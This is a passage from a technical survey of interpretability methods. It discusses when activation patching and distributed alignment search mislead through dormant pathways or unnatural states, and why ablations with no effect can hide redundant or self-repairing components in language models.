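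Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a faithful direction can have a large nullspace part. The activations that real inputs produce occupy only part of the space, in this case the line through (1, 0, 1). Nothing in training requires this variation to avoid the nullspace, and here this variation includes *h*₁. They agree that MLPs between communicating components will often contain directions like the one in GPT-2, but they regard this as a fact about the geometry of representations. They are right that a nullspace part is not suspicious in itself. But the evidence from GPT-2 goes beyond the presence of a nullspace part, because the effect largely disappeared without that part and when the whole MLP was patched.

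### Whether the search found anything

Wu and colleagues also dispute that the GPT-2 result was a success. The learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, while DAS had reached an IIA of around 85% on Alpaca. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit measure can make a trivial effect look large. If the model's probability for the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit measure would fall by about 50%, but the model's behaviour would not change.

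That example is very different from what happened in GPT-2, where the odds fell from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component can matter without being able to change the prediction on its own. Four heads write the name-position signal, and three components as influential as the MLP direction could together change the prediction.

In the reply's experiments, Wu and colleagues learned a direction in each layer-8 attention head separately. Every head scored 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had found responsible for the signal. Those two heads together scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across heads, so a score near zero doesn't show that a component is irrelevant.

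The two sides nevertheless agree about this MLP. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. They infer that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position, and someone who relied on IIA would not have claimed otherwise. Makelov and colleagues report much higher success rates for using DAS to change which fact a larger GPT-2 model recalled, but Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted and tested on a single pair of facts.

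If someone did find a convincing case, Wu and colleagues would call it "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

### The choice of basis

The original paper concedes that the three-unit example depends on how one describes the hidden layer. Suppose we replace its three coordinates with projections on

(1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3.

The activation becomes approximately (0.71*x*, −1.22*x*, 0), and the output is 1.41 times the first coordinate plus 1.73 times the third. The first coordinate, which was the illusory direction, now carries *x* to the output. The second varies with *x* but has no effect on the output, and the third is dormant. The old *h*₃ direction is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant coordinates. Both descriptions are correct, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

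Wu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity by writing the network's computation as *x* − *x* + *x*. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes *x*, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −*x*, and *h*₃ contributes *x*. The first two units can therefore be described either as doing nothing or as containing two copies of the signal that cancel. Patching only one copy stops them from cancelling.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP in GPT-2 could also contain two cancelling signals, and note that researchers have seen some attention heads counteract others. They consider this explanation less likely for the MLP, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components contained them. Their best evidence is the control with random weights. It shows that the cancelling description can apply even to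 an untrained layer, though it doesn't make the description mathematically false.

The explanation Makelov and colleagues prefer also assumes that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. If we could freely mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, as the change of coordinates mixes *h*₃ with the other units, we would have much less reason to call the MLP direction illusory. They defend the assumption with evidence that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work. So the case against the MLP direction depends on what researchers know about GPT-2's components and can't be made from the toy network's algebra alone.

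### States the network never enters

A patched state can be unnatural without being misleading. Patching *h*₃ produces (1, 0, 5), although *h*₁ and *h*₃ are equal on every real input. The mismatch is harmless because the output ignores *h*₁. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such functionally irrelevant activity the "behavioral null-space". The mixture patch, in contrast, changes the output by setting *h*₂ to 2, a value it never takes. (This distinction also assumes that the original units are the right ones. In the rotated description, patching *h*₃ is what moves the dormant coordinate.)

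Both sides accept that patching the MLP direction changes GPT-2's output, but they disagree about how to interpret this. The effect of a dormant pathway is not evidence that the network uses that pathway in normal operation. The pathway does count as part of the network's causal structure if the aim is to describe everything the network would do under any change to its activations. These claims are compatible, but only the first is about how GPT-2 normally finds the right name.

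Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing a learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same location, because copying the whole state involves no learning. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of the state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. In the three-unit network, the sum is exact. With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, patching the three directions in Wu and colleagues' description changes the output by 4, −4 and 4, and patching the whole state changes it by their sum, 4.

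For GPT-2, the approximation implies that the rest of the MLP offsets the learned direction. The whole MLP scored −8% and the direction alone scored 46.7%, so the remaining directions should contribute about −55%. The validated residual-stream direction also scored higher than its whole state, by 17 percentage points, but that whole state had a large effect too.

This comparison shows how much of the effect the network itself produces at that location. Tanyel and Ayvaz say it can't settle whether to call the extra effect an illusion or latent structure. They also leave open whether inputs, and not only edits to activations, could activate such hidden pathways. No input can do so in the three-unit network, because *h*₂ is 0 whatever *x* is. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues showed only that the pathway was largely dormant on sentences from the indirect-object task. If other text activates the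 pathway, the network does use it, though not for this task.

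## How common misleading interventions are and how to detect them

A patch can produce the right answer through a pathway that the network does not normally use, as in the three-unit network with its dormant direction. That example can't show how often this happens in practice or whether an experimenter could detect it.

### Why patched states are often unnatural

Swapping parts of activations between inputs easily produces combinations that no input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate this with a class of inputs whose activations fill a disc of radius *r*. With the centre at (0, 0), one activation lies at (*r*, 0) and another at (0, *r*). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural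 activation. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this, because it contains every combination of its coordinate values.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models: adding the difference between two classes' average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace to patch. They measured the earth mover's distance between modified and natural activations, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three, it was larger than the distance between comparable sets of natural activations. This doesn't invalidate the methods, because later layers may ignore the difference.

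### When an unnatural state is misleading

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation being studied. For example, if later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 5 to 1 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. Which label applies depends on the claim, because a hidden pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the network normally produces it.

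Their example of a pernicious case has an activation of four numbers that feeds three later units:

*u*₁ = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5), *u*₂ = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5), *u*₃ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄).

The network outputs "A" if the three units add up to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

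| State | Activation | Later units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

Both patches succeed, but the first works through *u*₃, which is inactive on every natural input. The second produces exactly the same later activity as a natural A. Both patched activations are about 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so an experimenter could not tell them apart by that distance alone.

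Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In this example, both patched activations become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer returns to "B". They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the original effect. But the new activation is the average of the two A activations, and no input produces that either. The test is also too strict here, because it reverses the effect of the second patch, whose later activity was entirely normal.

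A patch may also look safe only because the experimenter tried too few contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", that depends partly on a context value. After the first patch, the network switches to "C" once this value exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural activations the value would have to exceed 1.25.

### Keeping patched states closer to natural ones

One remedy is to penalise unnatural states while DAS is learning what to patch. If a patched activation ĥ is supposed to have certain values of the causal model's variables, the experimenter averages natural activations that have those values. Calling this average h*, Grant and colleagues add the penalty

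½|ĥ − h*|² − ½cos(ĥ, h*),

where the last term is the cosine of the angle between the two. On the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

They also tried replacing the usual DAS objective with a version of the penalty that applies only to the dimensions assigned to each variable. On synthetic data with ten classes, this reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes outside the training set. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and as Grant and colleagues acknowledge, a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

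*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, uses distance as a warning sign. It measures how far a patched activation is from the average natural one, relative to the natural spread in each direction. It flags distances above 2, then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs, and harmless otherwise. This rule would label any distant state with a large effect pernicious, even one that works through ordinary later activity. The threshold of 2 also looks too low. With *d* dimensions, a typical natural activation is about √*d* from the average by this measure, so with hundreds of dimensions the library would flag nearly everything unless it rescales the distance.

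*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead controls for how far an intervention moves the activations. In Gemma 3, interventions at two adjacent token positions moved the activations by similar amounts but had very different effects on the model's expressed confidence. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but a hidden pathway that only one of the two positions can activate would give the same result.

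### Planting hidden pathways

To find out whether such checks work, one needs interventions for which the right verdict is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

max(0, *u*·*x* − *b*),

where *x* is the input to a later layer and *u* is a chosen direction. They set *b* higher than *u*·*x* ever gets on the test prompts, so the unit stays silent and the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes *x* far enough along *u* activates the unit, which then affects the answer.

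The models had to choose a verb ("The keys near the cabinet" takes "are") or a pronoun ("The king from Paris said that" takes "he"). For each of 1,405,500 interventions, Liu and Chen compared the model's answer when the planted pathways were on with its answer when they were off. They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the predicted answer only with the pathways on.

Some pathways used new units, and others pushed existing neurons beyond their normal range. The hardest kind to detect spread its influence over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual.

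### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each neuron in the later multi-layer perceptrons, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.2%. They then repeat the patched run with every neuron clamped, so that any value outside its range moves to the nearest limit. If *m* is the margin by which the patched model prefers its answer and *m*′ is the margin after clamping, the score is

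(*m* − *m*′) ÷ (the median margin on natural prompts),

or zero if clamping increases the margin. For instance, a margin that falls from 3 to 0.5 when the natural median is 2.5 gives a score of 1.

This test would distinguish the two patches in the four-number example. On natural A inputs, *u*₃ is always 0. Clamping it to 0 removes the "A" answer after the first patch but changes nothing after the second. However, a patch that set *u*₁ to 0.25 and *u*₂ to 0.5 would go undetected, because each value is normal for its unit even though the two never occur together.

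To compare tests, Liu and Chen calculated the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. For a useless test, this probability would be 0.5. The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks.

| Test | Some neuron leaves its normal range | Every neuron stays in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
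| Distance from the flat space that best fits nearby natural activations (local PCA) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity towards natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Both distance tests often did worse than guessing, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change. The good results for clamping in the first column follow partly from how wrong-mechanism successes were defined. When the pathway consists of new silent units, clamping switches them off, which is almost the same operation used in the definition.

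DAS often found the planted pathways when Liu and Chen trained it on models that contained them. For pathways that used new units or out-of-range neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the share was 0.2–7% in GPT-2 and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural later activity reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

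### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, because planted pathways can't show how often networks develop such pathways on their own. For whole-state patching, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task scored above 1.

Liu and Chen then restricted DAS to search where the main signal should be absent, excluding the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the directions in which activations vary most. When they excluded only the DAS direction and the single most variable direction, the search still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of those successes scored above 1. They take this as a sign that the genuine signal extends beyond a few directions.

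In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement scored above 1 when the search excluded one highly variable direction, and 47 of 155 did when it excluded four. In both cases, this was about 30% of the successes but about 2% of all attempts, because the restricted searches rarely succeeded. These high-scoring patches involved ordinarily active neurons outside their normal range, not dormant ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the model's true mechanism and because clamping can overstate a patch's dependence on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamp.

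The low rates elsewhere are evidence only about pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80–94% of successes that used the wrong mechanism when a neuron could leave its range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. The test clamps only perceptron neurons at the final token, so it can also miss pathways through attention or other positions. The tasks were also simple, with only two possible answers per prompt.

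### Why part of a state can have more effect than the whole

Another warning sign in published results is that patching a learned direction often moves the output further than copying the entire activation, even though the direction is only one part of that activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a calculation that treats the output as a linear function of the state over the range of the patch. This linear treatment is exact for the three-unit network and approximate for language models.

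Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let *w* list how fast the output changes as each coordinate increases. Patching the whole state changes the output by *w*·Δ. Patching along a direction *d* of length 1 moves the activation by (*d*·Δ)*d*, so it changes the output by

(*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ).

The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others is negative.

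To find the largest possible effect, let *θ* be the angle between *w* and Δ, and let *φ* be the angle between Δ and *d*. The best *d* lies in the same plane as *w* and Δ, because any part of it outside that plane adds nothing to either factor. The effect is then

|*w*||Δ| cos(*θ* − *φ*) cos *φ* = ½|*w*||Δ|[cos *θ* + cos(2*φ* − *θ*)],

which is greatest when *φ* = *θ*/2, so that *d* lies halfway between Δ and *w*. Since |*w*||Δ| cos *θ* = *w*·Δ, the maximum is

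½(*w*·Δ + |*w*||Δ|).

In the three-unit network, *w* = (0, 2, 1) and a unit change in the input gives Δ = (1, 0, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, while |*w*||Δ| = √5 × √2 ≈ 3.16, so the maximum effect of patching along one direction is about 2.08. Patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along the best direction, roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), gives an output of about 9.3 instead of 5. The overshoot is obvious when the output is numerical, but on a two-answer task it would count as a success under IIA.

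For a single pair of inputs, intervening along some direction always has a larger effect than intervening on the whole state, unless *w* and Δ point the same way. There may be no such direction when the same one has to be used for many different pairs. On a version of the indirect-object task with twenty names, Tanyel and Ayvaz found no single direction whose average effect matched that of the whole state.

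### The training objective and the excess

The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the predicted answer, so training can favor a patch that has a larger effect than the source input itself would have.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen language models, first at the last layer's activation for the final token. The output depends entirely on this activation, so copying all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. With the usual objective, the learned direction typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting directions with an objective that penalised the squared difference from the effect of replacing the input, the typical effect was within 3% of that target.

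Inside six smaller models, ordinary DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence part. Training DAS to match the input's full effect didn't solve the problem there, because one location may normally contribute only a little of that effect. Training it to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same location removed most of the excess. This is partly by construction, since DAS was trained to match that value. The result shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the remaining direction is the one the network uses.

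When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights at their original values, 58% of the total excess disappeared. A learned patch can make the model attend to a position that it would otherwise mostly ignore, even when patching the whole state there would not. Liu and Chen's test might miss this kind of route.

### A sentiment direction that scored above 100%

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used DAS to find a direction for whether a text is positive or negative. On simple film reviews in Pythia-1.4b, patching along it scored 109.8%, where 100% means that the model's preference between a positive and a negative word moved all the way to its value on the source input. A direction from a linear probe scored 71.1%. They trained the DAS direction to change the preference as much as possible, with no upper limit.

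Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the code calculated the score by patching every position in a layer. Copying the whole state at all those positions scores exactly 100%, so the extra 9.8 points can't be an effect the network itself produces there. But the code trained the direction by patching only the adjective, so the objective didn't directly reward a higher score on the final test.

The excess may also be due to chance, since the test used only 22 to 28 prompts per model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated it, Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Of the seven models they tried, six had intervals that included 100%, and the seventh interval was entirely below it. Pythia-410m showed the clearest sign of a real excess. It scored 198.8%, and its interval included 100% only after a correction for the small sample.

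This doesn't show that the sentiment direction is spurious. On real film reviews, it still scored 47.0% and reversed 53.5% of the model's judgements. It outperformed the probe's direction, but that is weak evidence that it isolates sentiment better, because DAS was optimised for a larger effect and the probe was not.

### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing a learned intervention with whole-state patching. The experimenter patches the whole state at the same location and measures both its effect alone and the effect it adds to a patch of another part of the sentence. The larger of these two effects is the reference. If the learned intervention has a larger effect than the reference, the excess does not strengthen the evidence about that location. If the reference is not above zero, the learned intervention's effect is no evidence that the network uses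 the location.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B processes a review that says "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At layer 10, patching the whole state at "cherished" has about 10% of the effect of changing the input, while patching the DAS direction has 86%. Holding attention fixed removes 89% of the DAS effect. A researcher who saw only the DAS result would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on that word at that layer.

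The reference can be too low if the network uses a location only in combination with two or more others. It also measures only the size of an effect, not the path through the network that produces it. In the three-unit network, the misleading mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ has exactly the same effect as the whole layer, so it passes the comparison with the reference unless the experimenter has a reason to treat those two units as a separate component.

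## Why an intervention with no effect does not show that information is unused

An intervention can also have no effect even when the network uses the information it targets. Concluding that the information is unused would then be a mistake, the opposite of the one a dormant pathway causes. This possibility casts doubt on findings that information is decodable but unused, because most of them rest on an intervention that changed little or nothing.

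Suppose a network has one input, *x*, which is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, each copy it, and the output is the larger of the two, max(*h*₁, *h*₂). When *x* is 1, setting either unit to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other unit is still 1. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Someone who tested the units only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

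### Overdetermined effects

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. On David Lewis's counterfactual test, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw only if the bottle would have stayed whole without it, and likewise for Billy's. Either rock would have broken the bottle alone, so the shattering depends on neither throw. Lewis didn't think that an effect has to depend on its cause in this way, but Mueller argues that interpretability research takes the counterfactual approach for granted and so systematically misses redundant causes.

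In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw is clearly the cause, but the bottle would still have broken without it. Mueller writes that ablation would detect the component in Suzy's position and miss the backup. That seems right only if the backup is an imperfect replacement. If it is a perfect one, removing either component alone does not change the output.

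Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one still has an effect, but it can be misleadingly small. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to a total that starts at −2, and the network converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. With both neurons the probability is 0.998, with one it is 0.88, and with neither it is 0.12. Removing one neuron lowers the probability by 0.12, and removing both lowers it by 0.88. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time and ignored effects below 0.2 would discard both.

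Mueller argues that missing even a few causes can be a problem, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the findings against those kinds.

Single units in a trained language model can also appear unused. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating a unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (about 0.0014 bits). The paper attributes this to redundancy, partly because ablating units together did more damage than their separate effects would suggest. It recommends ablating a direction, which removes the feature from all the units that carry it.

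### Later components that compensate

Preemption does occur in language models, where researchers call it self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first was its direct effect, or how much its own output adds to the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred next token. The second was how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. They expected the logit to fall by at least the direct effect, since ablation also deprives later layers of input. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less.

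In one language model, ablating an attention layer often made a later one contribute more. Late perceptron layers, which normally lowered the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could have explained this compensation, but the model was trained without it.

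Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

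Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, which amplifies everything that remains. If *r* is the old size divided by the new one, the logit changes by

(*r* − 1) × (original logit) + *r* × (change in direct effect).

With an original logit of 15 and *r* = 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in size could therefore explain all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

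They also found neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The ablation correctly measures the head's net effect, but it understates how much the later computation responds to the head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair generally. They studied four language models judging statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons gradually, from its normal value (*λ* = 1) to its value on the opposite statement (*λ* = −1), and measured how much each later direction contributed to the verdict. The contribution roughly followed a straight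 line,

*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*,

where *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the core. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means that the direction supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the core's signal weakens. On this account, no component switches on in response to damage, because the same relationship already holds in the intact model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, perhaps because swapping a value need not shrink the stream as deleting it does. They tested one task, and chose directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

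Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe backups as dormant instead. They ablated the three main name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The model's margin for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

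The backups initially contributed 0.57, so they were not completely dormant, and their contribution grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads. Both results fit a graded response better than a switch. Either way, ablating only the name movers would make their contribution to the intact model's answer look much smaller than it is.

### Erasure that leaves the information behind

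An experimenter who tries to remove a variable may not succeed. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked this with separately trained probes. An intervention is complete if it changes the target property as intended, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. For the removal of a two-valued property, such as singular or plural, completeness is

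1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|,

averaged over examples, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to "plural" after the intervention.

Researchers tried to remove the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) from BERT's final layer using INLP and another linear erasure method. At the settings that best balanced completeness and selectivity, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and the other method scored 0.30. A score of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep, which used the same classifiers as INLP but pushed each activation towards the opposite number, scored 1.00. At most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing verbs from 98.6% almost to zero, while INLP had a smaller and less consistent effect. A researcher who used only INLP could have underestimated how much BERT relies on grammatical number.

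Canby and colleagues point out that the probes were not trained on erased activations, and no sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how the probes respond to activations unlike those in their training data. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later applied the same measures to larger language models, again comparing methods that change a property's value.

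Even perfect linear erasure can leave a variable available to later layers. Suppose a coordinate *h* is +1 or −1, equally often, when a picture shows water, and always 0 when it shows land. Its average is 0 in both cases, so *LEACE*'s formula would leave it unchanged. But two units in the next layer, max(0, *h*) and max(0, −*h*), add up to 1 for water and 0 for land, so that layer can make the information linearly readable.

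Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found something similar when they applied linear erasure to a vision model during training. A newly fitted linear probe scored 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and a linear probe could read the concept again within two layers. If linearly erasing a variable has no effect, later layers may be using the information about it that remains.

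Later layers may also infer a removed variable from something correlated with it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore trained nonlinear probes and separate probes within each class of the task, and found that low linear leakage overall did not guarantee low leakage within a class. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) found that some information remained after applying *LEACE*'s method to language models, but its results could not show whether correlations or a nonlinear code preserved it.

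Erasing information at only one layer may also leave it available at others. When *LEACE* erased part of speech at every layer, it fitted each eraser to the activations produced by the previous erasures. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead targets information that nonlinear classifiers can recover, and in some settings it brought their accuracy close to chance. It erases more when it keeps fewer dimensions, so strengthening the test for use also risks removing other information.

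### Outputs that do not call on the information

English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form for singular and plural subjects. If a researcher erased the subject's number and tested only whether a model could complete "The dogs" with "slept", the result would not show whether the model uses number to choose between "is" and "are". Rushing and Nanda found that individual heads have large direct effects on only a small share of tokens, so they examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. An average over all text could hide the effect of such a head.

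Measuring only accuracy can also hide an intervention's effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that favour particular names in the indirect-object task. Ablating one feature reduced the model's margin by 0.67 on prompts where the name it favours was the answer, yet ablating fifteen features together left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The paper concludes that GPT-2 has redundant pathways for the task. But features for other names may matter little on a given prompt, and if the margin is large enough, the model can still answer correctly without the feature that does matter.

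A state can also affect later states without affecting the output. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Someone who recorded only whether the hiker survived would miss the boulder's effect on the ducking.

Mueller found a similar gap in an account of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. The account included a layer-3 feature for "the next item in a sequence" but nothing that produced it, because researchers had kept only features that affected the next-token prediction. Mueller then measured effects on the layer-3 feature itself and found earlier features, some responding to particular numbers, others to lists of numbers, and others to increasing sequences.

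### What makes a null result more convincing

Intervening on several parts of a system at once can reveal redundant causes. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which silencing a motor area in one hemisphere disturbed the activity that precedes a movement, but the activity quickly recovered. When experimenters silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended.

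Gong and colleagues look for such partners systematically by scoring a component on how much more its ablation matters once the main components are removed. In the two-copy network, removing *h*₂ has an effect of 0 while *h*₁ is present and 1 after *h*₁ is removed, whereas removing an irrelevant unit would have no effect in either case. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of it in the intact model. On the indirect-object task, their score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Across several other mechanisms, though, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with measured repair. The researcher must also identify the main components first, and single ablations would not reveal them in the two-copy network.

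Denoising, which adds a signal back, can find redundant causes that removal misses. In the two-copy network, setting either unit to 1 when *x* is 0 changes the output to 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of test because most methods for finding circuits rely on removal.

Removing everything at once can miss an effect that removing only some components would reveal. Suppose an output is *x* + *h*₁ − *h*₂, and both units copy *x*. Removing both leaves the output at *x*, but removing only *h*₁ reduces it to 0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore requires the output to stay the same under any combination of ablations of the supposedly unimportant components. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the paper samples them.

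Measuring downstream states helps to show whether a network compensates for losing a component or doesn't use it. If later components change when an earlier one is removed, the experimenter can repeat the removal while holding the later components at their original values, and see whether the output changes. This works for self-repair but not for the two-copy network, where *h*₂ doesn't change when *h*₁ is removed.

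A null result also needs a positive control, which applies the same method to a case where the network is known to use the information. Darade and Thorat had such a control, because the same patch worked when the digit's position changed. Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that the control should resemble the kind of use being tested.

Suppose we start with even odds that a patch relies on a hidden pathway, and that the clamping test never gives a false alarm. If the test detects 80% of such cases, roughly its rate when some neuron left its normal range, a null result lowers the probability to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. If it detects only 2.6%, its highest rate when every neuron stayed in range, a null result leaves the probability at 49%.

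Testing an intervention on several tasks is better than testing it on one, because a state that has no effect on one task may matter on another. Rushing and Nanda report that the "backup" heads in GPT-2 sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, so it would be a mistake to call them unused because of their behaviour on the indirect-object task.

### Why "never used" is a stronger claim

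One specific effect shows that a state can matter, although the effect may have come through a dormant pathway. The claim that a network never uses a state covers every input and every combination of components that might hide the state's contribution. In GPT-2 Small, the 144 attention heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, without counting neurons or directions within activations.

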